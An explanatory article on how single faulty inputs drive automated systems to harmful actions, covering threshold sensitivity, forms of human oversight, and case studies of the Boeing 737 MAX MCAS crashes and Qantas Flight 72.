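# Oversight failures in automated systems where small input details cause large consequences

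## How one input can decide an automated action

Automated systems take in data, compute a result and act on it, often faster than a person could follow. An input is any item of that data: a sensor reading, a typed number, a unit, a label, a stored record or a setting. Most inputs are slightly wrong most of the time, without consequence. In some systems, though, one wrong or unimportant input can determine whether the system acts, and the people supervising it let the action go ahead. Such failures have happened in aviation, air traffic control, medicine, finance, driving, war and the testing of AI systems. They don't require AI, since even a system that compares two numbers can fail this way. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts systems that run on fixed rules as automated decision-making, along with those that use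 machine learning.

A hypothetical dam is 15 metres high and has a gauge that measures the depth of the water behind it. Whenever the gauge reads more than 12 metres, a computer opens an outlet valve a little further. One night the water is 8 metres deep, but a fault makes the gauge read 20. The valve keeps opening, and water floods a campsite downstream. The operator on duty sees "level high, valve opening" on a screen but does nothing, because the same message appears in every real flood. The computer followed its specification, and the valve and its motor worked, but nothing checked the gauge's reading before the valve opened.

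### The path from input to action

Engineers call the deciding part of such a system the controller. In a 2023 glossary VTT, Finland's technical research centre, describes it as the element that receives feedback from sensors and sends commands through actuators (the motors, valves and brakes that do the physical work). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, catalogue the ways this arrangement fails. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method in which analysts start from an action that would be dangerous and work backwards to whatever could make the controller issue it. With a stage for human review added at the end, the path has five steps:

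1. A sensor measures something, or a person or program enters a value. Errors start here in many dull ways. A sensor loses power, ages, or meets conditions its designers did not foresee; someone types the right number in the wrong unit; a program fetches a record that was true years ago. A second source would help. So would a plausibility check, an automatic test of whether the value is possible or agrees with other evidence: water cannot stand 20 metres deep behind a 15-metre dam.
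2. The system processes the value into a picture of its situation, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model. Readings can arrive late or out of order, and when one never arrives the software may assume a default. Comparing the new picture with the previous one would catch some of this, since a reservoir does not rise 12 metres in a minute.
3. The controller compares the picture with a threshold, a value at which it switches from one action to another. The threshold can sit in the wrong place, or the rule can act on a single reading where it might have waited for several.
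4. An actuator carries out the command. An authority limit, meaning a cap on how large, fast or frequent an action may be, leaves the input as wrong as before but holds down the damage.
5. A person reviews the action, before, during or after it. How much this is worth depends on what the reviewer can see. The dam's operator had a screen that drew on the same faulty gauge; a camera pointed at the water would have been another matter.

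Researchers on human–automation interaction divide the path from input to action slightly differently. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) credits the psychologist Raja Parasuraman with a model of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may gather and analyse data by itself but leave the decision to a person. The choice affects how much harm an error does. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automating the first two stages can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is only 70% reliable, while the usefulness of automated decisions and actions depends more heavily on people trusting them to the right degree. This fits the case of the dam, where an engineer who was merely shown a gauge reading of "20 metres"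 would have been puzzled by it.

### How a small error grows

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a number for how much one input matters. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains their standard vocabulary, defines the sensitivity of a measuring system as the change in its indication divided by the corresponding change in the quantity it measures. The same quotient works for an automated system in general:

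sensitivity = change in output ÷ change in input

(Medicine uses the word for something else, the share of sick people whom a test detects. The chemists' union IUPAC, in its entry *sensitivity of a measuring system*, warns readers not to confuse the two.)

In a smooth system, the sensitivity is easy to use. The University of Reading's *Introduction to sensitivity coefficients* explains that multiplying the uncertainty in an input by the sensitivity gives the uncertainty it contributes to the result. Suppose the dam's controller opened the valve 0.5 units for every metre of water, so that the sensitivity was the same at every water level. A gauge that read 0.2 metres high would then open the valve 0.1 units too far, which nobody downstream would notice.

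The dam's actual controller works by threshold. Each minute, which is one cycle, it checks the gauge; if the reading exceeds 12 it opens the valve by 2.5 units, on a scale where 0 is shut and 40 is fully open. Its sensitivity in a single cycle looks like this:

| Change in the reading (metres) | Change in input | Change in output (units) | Sensitivity (units per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
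| 11.9 to 12.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 12.1 to 20 | 7.9 | 0 | 0 |

A gauge error of 20 centimetres can open the valve in one part of the range, while an error of nearly 4 metres has no effect in another. Narrowing the middle interval to 11.99–12.01 metres raises the quotient to 125. The only limit on this increase is the JCGM's condition that the change in the quantity must be large compared with the instrument's resolution, which is roughly the smallest change it can show. The JCGM also notes that sensitivity can depend on the value of the quantity. An engineer who tested the controller at 8 and 10 metres would therefore measure a sensitivity of zero and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that gauge errors hardly matter.

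In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software held back the braking systems until it registered the aircraft as on the ground, which required a load of 6.3 tons on the wheels, but the wheels were hydroplaning. According to Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes stayed off for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas stresses that the software operated exactly as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons. A small difference in load can still decide whether the software allows braking, and the lower threshold presumably makes it somewhat easier for the software to treat a flying aircraft as landed.

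A threshold turns a small difference into a different action. Repetition then adds the actions up. If the false reading of 20 lasts for *n* cycles, the valve ends up at

2.5 × *n* units,

so after one cycle it stands at 2.5, and after four at 10, a quarter of the way open. The size of the error has dropped out of the formula. A false reading of 12.1 would have done exactly the same harm as the false 20, and it would have passed the plausibility check that asks whether the water is higher than the dam. What counts is how long the error lasts. An operator who needs three minutes to notice acts when the valve is already at 7.5. An authority limit of 5 units an hour would have stopped the movement after two cycles without anyone noticing anything.

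In a real flood, feedback would have stopped the controller. Feedback is information about the effects of an action that returns to the controller as a new input. If the water were at 12.3 metres, the open valve would let some out, the level would fall below 12 after perhaps two cycles, and the valve would stop at 5. With the faulty gauge, the reading stays at 20 however much water leaves the reservoir, so the controller keeps receiving the signal that started the action and never gets the lower reading that would end it. Feedback can also reinforce an action. A trading program that sells whenever a price falls can push the price down by selling, which triggers its next sale.

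The gauge is a single point of failure, a component or input whose error alone can make the whole system fail. NASA requires a space system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event, and uses the design and safety analysis to decide whether the backup should be similar or dissimilar to the original. It accepts other approaches for some hazards, such as structural failure and ionising radiation, where failure tolerance is not appropriate. For a water gauge, the usual remedy is redundancy, which means using several sources for the same job, but no single cause must be able to disable them all.

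### Wrong, misread and irrelevant inputs

The dam failed because of a wrong input: the gauge read 20 when the water stood at 8. Many systems fail on accurate inputs. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two kinds of failure, using the example of an automatic brake on an aircraft. While the anti-skid system is operating, the wheels can briefly stop turning, and the speed sensor correctly registers zero. If the controller takes zero wheel speed to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it does not apply the brakes, even though the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

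NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because of a brief sensor signal. According to Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, the legs unfolded during the descent as planned, and the footpad sensors picked up a vibration that was within the design specification. As required, they sent a momentary signal to the computer, which interpreted it as touchdown and shut down the descent engines, as specified. The lander fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. This cause is not proven, but if it is right, no component broke. A plausibility check on the signal alone would not have caught the error, because touchdown is a plausible reading for a footpad sensor. A check against other evidence, such as altitude, could have caught it.

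The line between a wrong input and a misread one is not always clear. Elsewhere in the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas list a zero wheel speed reading from locked wheels under inadequate feedback, as an example of a sensor reporting something correct but misleading. Whether the sensor or the interpretation is at fault depends on what one thinks the sensor was supposed to do. The distinction still matters for repairs, because a better sensor won't help a controller that draws the wrong conclusion from a correct reading.

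An irrelevant input is one that should have no effect. Such inputs are a particular problem for systems that learn from examples.

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Developers usually train it on examples labelled by people. It computes a score for each category, and the outcome often depends on whether a score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, two almost identical images that score 0.49 and 0.51 can lead to opposite outcomes. Developers don't specify which details of an image should count. Suppose a dam's owners train a classifier to recognise high water from photographs, and their staff took most of the high-water photographs at night, under floodlights. The classifier may learn to respond to the floodlights instead of the water. Researchers call an irrelevant detail that accompanied the right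 answer in the training data a shortcut feature. The owners can test for this one by switching on the floodlights at low water and checking whether the output changes.

A large language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It writes an answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest. When developers connect the model to tools (a browser, a command line, a company's database), some of its text becomes commands that other software carries out. Its input is all the text it works from, including the user's instruction, a web page it has opened and the name of a file. An engineer can read the dam controller's whole rule in one line and see that the colour of the valve doesn't matter. A language model has no such one-line rule, so testers have to try different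 inputs to find out which details matter.

### Three forms of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. It adds that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. The three common forms of oversight differ in what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

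When a person must approve an action before it happens, the process cannot produce its result without the human contribution. Baum and Laux (2026) call this a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. If the dam's operator had been required to confirm each step of 2.5 units, the false reading alone would not have moved anything.

When a human monitors a system and has the power to intervene, the action goes ahead unless they do. Baum and Laux call this a switch. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts only if the human approves next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that moving between these adjacent levels is a change of kind. The dam example supports this: with an inattentive operator, the valve stays at 0 if the computer needs approval, but is at 10 after four minutes if the operator has to veto.

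Reviewing an action afterwards comes too late to stop it and can only improve later ones. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Delay alone does not make this a separate form of oversight. Baum and Laux point out that a periodic review can still stop a bad decision if the organisation holds the decision back until the review is over.

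A gate makes inaction the default until a person approves the action, so it can cause harmful delays when inaction is dangerous. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes such a delay in the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019. The alarm system detected the fire, but French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm it first. The alarm message gave no exact location, the employee on duty was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

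Researchers also disagree about how much a yes-or-no approval is worth. Baum and Laux consider a mandatory sign-off a full link in the causal chain, however routine it has become. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for cases where a person can only let the process run or halt it, because that person never changes what the system computes, only whether the result comes out. They contrast this with a person who chooses among several results, or who exchanges questions and answers with the system as it works. Each view seems right for different cases. A "no" is enough to keep a valve shut, but when a medical dose should be smaller, a "no" leaves the patient without the drug, so the reviewer needs a way to correct the number.

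All three forms rely on a reviewer who weighs the evidence independently. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated output, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. The EDPS argues that if an approver accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it.

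## The Boeing 737 MAX and its single angle-of-attack sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other after flight-control software acted on a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground near Ejere on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. All 346 died. Each aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and comparing the two readings would have shown that something was wrong, but the software used only one.

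### Angle of attack and the purpose of MCAS

Angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the nose's angle to the horizon, because an aircraft that sinks with its nose level meets the air from below. A larger angle of attack gives more lift, up to a limit. Beyond it, the air stops following the wing's upper surface, the wing loses much of its lift, and the aircraft stalls.

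The 737 measures its angle of attack with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that turn with the airflow. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the aircraft also uses these readings to calculate other flight data, so a faulty vane can make the airspeed and altitude shown to the pilots wrong.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that in Boeing's tests these engines and their housings pushed the nose further up at high angles of attack and medium speeds. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down. Later in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

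MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The whole surface pivots, and its angle determines the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody pulls or pushes the control column. Adjusting this angle is called trimming. The cockpit scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 units, each equal to one degree. Lion Air 610 began its take-off at 6.6 units.

### How MCAS worked

The fullest description of the original logic is in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee. It comes down to five steps:

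1. The aircraft has two flight control computers, and only the one acting as master ran MCAS. The master took its angle of attack from the vane on its own side. The left computer was master after power-up, and the role then alternated from flight to flight.
2. MCAS became active if the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, which varied with the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound).
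3. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down, by an amount that depended on the angle and the Mach number. The first activation on Lion Air 610 lasted about 10 seconds and took the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units.
4. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Using the switches also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

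The fourth step never happened because the faulty vane, like the dam's gauge, kept reading high however far the nose dropped. In the fifth step, the pilots' own correction then set off the next activation. KNKT traces this to an assumption that crews would use the switches to fully restore neutral trim. If a crew restored it only partly, the next activation would start with the stabiliser lower than before, and the software did not limit the number of activations. At the rate of the first activation, three uncorrected ones would have moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to the bottom of the scale.

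MCAS also trimmed at the faster of the aircraft's two trim speeds, while the pilots' switches work at the slower one when the flaps are up. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch longer than MCAS had run to undo its trim.

Pulling back on the column helped less on the MAX than on older 737s, where it triggers a cutout that stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling the aircraft towards a stall, so Boeing disabled this cutout while MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop MCAS for good with a pair of switches on the centre console that cut power to the trim motor, but they then lost electric trim and had to turn a wheel by hand.

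### Two Lion Air flights with the same faulty vane

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing speed and altitude faults on the captain's display since 26 October. Two days later, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21° too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. KNKT found that Xtra Aerospace, a company that repaired such sensors, had no written instructions for one of the instruments it could use to calibrate them.

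The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for the whole flight. When the flaps were up, the trim ran nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and it ran again. After several rounds they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself, and the captain switched off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. A third pilot, off duty, was also in the cockpit. The NTSB credits the discovery to the crew as a whole, so its account doesn't show how much the third pilot, who had no controls to handle, contributed.

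In Jakarta the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. He did not report the stick shaker or that he had needed to switch off the trim, the two facts most useful to the next crew. Before the next departure, the voice recorder captured no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems.

Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the following morning. At 80 knots on the runway, the flight recorder already showed the vanes' readings about 21° apart. The stick shaker started again, and the captain's displayed speed and altitude differed from the first officer's. Two minutes into the flight, with the flaps up, MCAS activated for the first time. The crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes, although nothing in KNKT's account suggests that they saw the connection. At one point an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while the captain's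 display showed 306 knots and the controller's radar showed a ground speed of 322. A little later the crew raised the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

For more than five minutes, the captain used his trim switch to undo each MCAS activation, usually leaving the stabiliser between 5 and 6 units. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him over a minute to find, and answering a controller who kept giving new headings. That checklist matched the alerts the crew saw, but they never reached the Runaway Stabilizer checklist, which would have stopped MCAS.

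At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's minute-by-minute account mentions no briefing about the trim. The rest took just over a minute:

| MCAS starts (local time) | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Recorded trim (units) | Pull on his column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | – |
| 6:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s in two presses | 3.4 | 65 |
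| 6:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 |
| 6:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 |
| 6:31:53 | until the recording ends | – | – | – |

The captain kept the aircraft in the air through about 20 MCAS activations, but he probably didn't know what he was correcting, since neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned the system. In the final minute, he asked a controller to keep other aircraft clear. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain answered that it was okay. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of about 42 kilograms, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

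### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The Ethiopian aircraft also had a fault in its left vane, but a different one. Shortly after take-off, the vane's reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right vane's. No airliner climbs at such an angle, so even a crude plausibility check on the single vane could have rejected the value. The Lion Air error was harder to detect from one vane alone. At one point the left vane read 18° while the right read −3°, and 18° is a possible angle of attack.

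The NTSB describes the sequence from the recorder data. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS activated again, and he reversed all of the new movement but not what remained from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which was the correct step and came sooner than it had with the crew who survived.

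Switching off the electric trim motor left the pilots with a stabiliser stuck too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the columns to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on. The inputs were too short to restore the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and the nose went down.

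### What Boeing and the regulator assumed

Boeing's safety assessment considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake and classed it as "major", the second-lowest of four levels ("minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic"). The class determined the requirements that the equipment had to meet. US rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, meaning one that prevents continued safe flight and landing. MCAS could therefore rely on one angle-of-attack vane only if a mistaken activation was less than catastrophic.

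The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that a crew would easily recognise unwanted trim, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions drew on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action", so that high control forces would not last for any significant time.

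Boeing used a simulator to test its assumptions about pilot response, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a failed vane. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop in an otherwise quiet cockpit. A real vane failure also sets off the stick shaker and produces conflicting speed and altitude readings, each with its own procedure, before MCAS activates. The NTSB found none of these effects in the tests or in the assessment it reviewed. It examined only three flights, including one that landed safely, and concluded that on all three the crews responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions.

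The first hazard assessments also dealt with an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS for flight at low speeds, where the air presses less hard on the tail and the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. According to the NTSB, Boeing revisited the assessments by having pilots evaluate the change in a motion simulator, and the hazard class stayed at "major". However, the simulation did not include the alerts that a failed vane would bring. Boeing had also classified the hazard of a single run of MCAS to its maximum, while the Lion Air captain faced a more serious one, with a new run every 10 or 15 seconds.

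An alert that compared the two vanes already existed. The message "AOA DISAGREE" was supposed to appear on every MAX when the readings differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety review board also concluded that the mistake did not affect safety, though the company brought the correction forward.

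Boeing's reasoning has some merit for the pilots, because the procedure for the alert required no action from them. But the alert would have helped maintenance engineers. KNKT found that the faults the crew reported in Jakarta could have led to a repair only through the maintenance tasks for that alert, and the crew could not report it because the aircraft was unable to display it. If the alert had been displayed and reported, an engineer would have had a reason to look at the vane on the night before the accident.

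The FAA saw much of this through Boeing's documents. Manufacturers write the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. It also delegates parts of certification to an organisation inside Boeing, which a dedicated FAA office oversees. An FAA reviewer who read the stabiliser assessment would have learned that MCAS could move the trim by mistake, but not that the same fault would set off many other cockpit warnings. The reviewer would also have found it hard to object to the assumed pilot reaction, because it came from the FAA's own guidance. According to Bellamy's (2019) summary of the Indonesian report, KNKT attributed the breakdown in certification oversight to both Boeing and the FAA. The US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report has a full chapter on the delegation of authority, with sections on conflicts of interest and poorly managed communication during certification.

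### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's investigators, the EAIB, published their findings in December 2022. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named the probable cause as the repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued in response to the false reading. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes the EAIB report as blaming only Boeing. The NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, published its objections on its own website and complained that the EAIB had left its comments out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

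Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB and the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, objected to the EAIB's account of the crew's role and accused it of ignoring or suppressing information from both flight recorders. Some participants in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater part than the design. The NTSB also called it misleading to say that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. In November 2018, the FAA had also directed pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

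These points justify some criticism of the Ethiopian crew that would not apply to Lion Air's, because the Ethiopian crew had better information and the last activation was possible only because the trim motor had power again. It's less clear that they could have done much better given the stabiliser's position and the force they had to hold. And if pilots on three flights all failed to respond as the design required, better pilots are not a very promising remedy. The NTSB and BEA were still right to want the crew's actions in the report, because designers can't correct an assumption about pilots without knowing in detail how real ones behaved. Even the NTSB's 2019 recommendations didn't supply that detail. In the NTSB's announcement of them, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they dealt with the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

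The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The EAIB pointed to an electrical fault in the aircraft, while the NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* sets out the evidence for a bird. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, calculated that a bird of about half a pound could have broken the vane at 170 knots, and its wind-tunnel tests reproduced the near-instant jump in the reading. The cockpit also showed that the vane's heating had failed, which is consistent with the heating circuit breaking along with the vane.

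A bird strike seems the better explanation because it accounts for both the jump and the heating failure. MCAS would have behaved the same way in either case, but the cause matters for prevention. An electrical fault might have been limited to one aircraft or production line, whereas any aircraft can hit a bird on any flight, and quality control at the factory can't prevent that.

### The redesign and the later MAX models

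Boeing changed the three features of MCAS that had made the false reading so dangerous. In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and would never move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not override it with the control column. The aircraft returned to commercial service in 2020.

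With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. This is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it and the system can safely stay inactive when the sensors disagree. A faulty sensor can still trigger the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed reading. Adding more sensors does not always solve the problem, as a 2008 incident on a Qantas Airbus with three of them showed.

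US law now requires a further improvement. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a means for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. In the system Boeing describes, the aircraft keeps its two vanes, and five software monitors check whether each one behaves as a vane should at that point of the flight. This differs from computing a third value from other instruments, as the word "synthetic" might suggest. At take-off, for example, a vane's reading should rise briefly as the nose lifts, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A sudden very high reading together with a loss of heating current suggests that something has struck the vane. When a check fails, the software blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" with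 the affected side. They can also silence the stick shaker with a new switch, which Canada's regulator had demanded.

These checks fit both accidents closely. A vane that read 18° at around 300 knots would presumably have failed the test for a value near zero, and the Ethiopian vane's failure matches the description of a bird strike almost exactly. Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. The company ran this test itself, on failures that had already happened, and it provides little evidence about a kind of failure that none of the five monitors is designed to detect.

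The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 (FAA, 2026) and the larger MAX 10 on 20 October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The second approval triggered two legal deadlines. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for any newly built MAX without the enhancements, and from October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. Until then, airlines can keep flying the older models with the redesigned MCAS but without the new monitors.

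## Corrupted flight data on Qantas Flight 72 and the Airbus A320

The Airbus A330 had the redundancy that the first version of MCAS lacked. It carries three sources of angle-of-attack data, and its computers compare them 25 times a second. On 7 October 2008, one of the three sent brief false values on Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft dived twice, although the other two sources kept working normally. In 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air, apparently because of a fault in a flight control computer. Airbus then asked airlines to change the software or hardware on around 6,000 aircraft.

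### How the A330 combined three readings

Each source consists of a vane and an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which converts raw measurements into values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Three primary flight control computers receive these values. One acts as master and calculates how far each control surface should move, while the other two monitor it and can take over. The pilot's sidestick also sends signals to these computers rather than moving the control surfaces directly.

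According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the computers used the middle of the three values for most quantities, a simple form of voting. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the vanes sit. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, so the middle value would be wrong even if the left vane were correct. Airbus therefore used the average of sources 1 and 2, one from each side, and kept source 3 for comparison.

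An average lets part of any error through, so Airbus added three protections:

- If a source differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over 1 second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as source 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- A rate limit kept the value from changing quickly.

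The 1-second test ran during the 1.2-second hold. The computers would reject a vane stuck at a false reading before the hold ended and carry on with the other two, and a single short spike would be over by then. At the end of the hold, the computers took one fresh average of sources 1 and 2 without comparing it with source 3 or applying the rate limit. Airbus wanted a fresh value then because it considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old one while manoeuvring.

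### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

This left a gap. A false value could get through if it vanished within a second and another one was present at the moment the hold ended. Airbus reconstructed the first dive by simulation, looking for readings that would produce the recorded movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose:

| Time after the first spike began | Source 1 | Source 2 | Value the computers used |
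|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | false spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Before 1 s | back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (fresh average) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | back to normal | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

The new average was (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2, or about 26°, and the computers responded as they would to an approaching stall. The automatic stall protection moved the elevators 4° nose-down. Another automatic function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6°.

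The rate limit then prolonged the dive. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds because the limit let the false 26° fall only gradually. A somewhat larger spike would have caused a gentler dive. If the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a simpler set of control rules without the stall protection, leaving only the 6° command. With source 2 at 2.3°, this would have required a reading of about 58° from source 1.

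### What the crew could do

The faulty unit began sending bad data at 12:40:26 local time, with the aircraft at 37,000 feet in clear weather. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, caution messages filled the crew's screen, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. The captain checked the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady, and flew by them.

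At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about 2 seconds, during which it lost 150 feet. It descended 690 feet in all before climbing back. The crew were still working through the messages when it dived again at 12:45:08, this time pitching down 3.5° and losing 400 feet.

The dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. Eleven passengers and a flight attendant had serious injuries. In the first dive, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling, including many of the 60 or more passengers seated with their seat belts undone.

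The crew could have prevented the first dive only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit. They had two minutes to do this but no good reason to, because the screen showed a fault in the unit's inertial part, which measures the aircraft's attitude and motion, but none in its air data. No procedure covered the situation, and the crew had no indication that a fluctuating display could lead to a command to the elevators. After the dives, the airline's maintenance staff suggested by satellite phone that the crew could switch off one of the primary computers. Doing so made no difference to the warnings, because the bad data came from elsewhere. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed at 13:32.

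Two other flights show how much the missing instruction mattered. The same unit on the same aircraft had failed in the same way in September 2006, when its false readings set off stall warnings for 30 minutes but did not affect the flight path. That crew switched off the air data after noticing an intermittent fault light. In December 2008, a similar unit failed on another Qantas A330. By then Airbus had issued a procedure, so the crew, who were presumably no better pilots than the crew of flight 72, knew which switch to use and switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

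### Why the backup computers repeated the dive

The A330's primary computers check themselves as well as their sensors. Each has two channels, running on separate hardware, that perform the same calculation and compare the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels so that a coding mistake in one would be unlikely to appear in the other.

During the first dive, the two channels of the master computer sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different elevator positions. The computer registered a fault and passed control of the elevators to a second computer, which soon became master as well. But the second computer used the same rule for angle of attack and the same faulty source, and less than three minutes later it commanded the second dive.

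Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. The separate teams could not have prevented it, because they all worked from the same incomplete specification. The monitoring did limit the damage. Further faults during the second dive made the computers switch to the simpler control rules, so the elevators moved by no more than 6°, and there was no third dive.

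### Where the false values came from

The angle-of-attack vane was probably working correctly. The ATSB concluded that the ADIRU's processor had intermittently combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, so the unit sent out other data labelled as angle of attack and marked as valid. Its built-in tests checked for impossible values, but that check ran before the processor attached the labels, and most of the false values were within the permitted range anyway.

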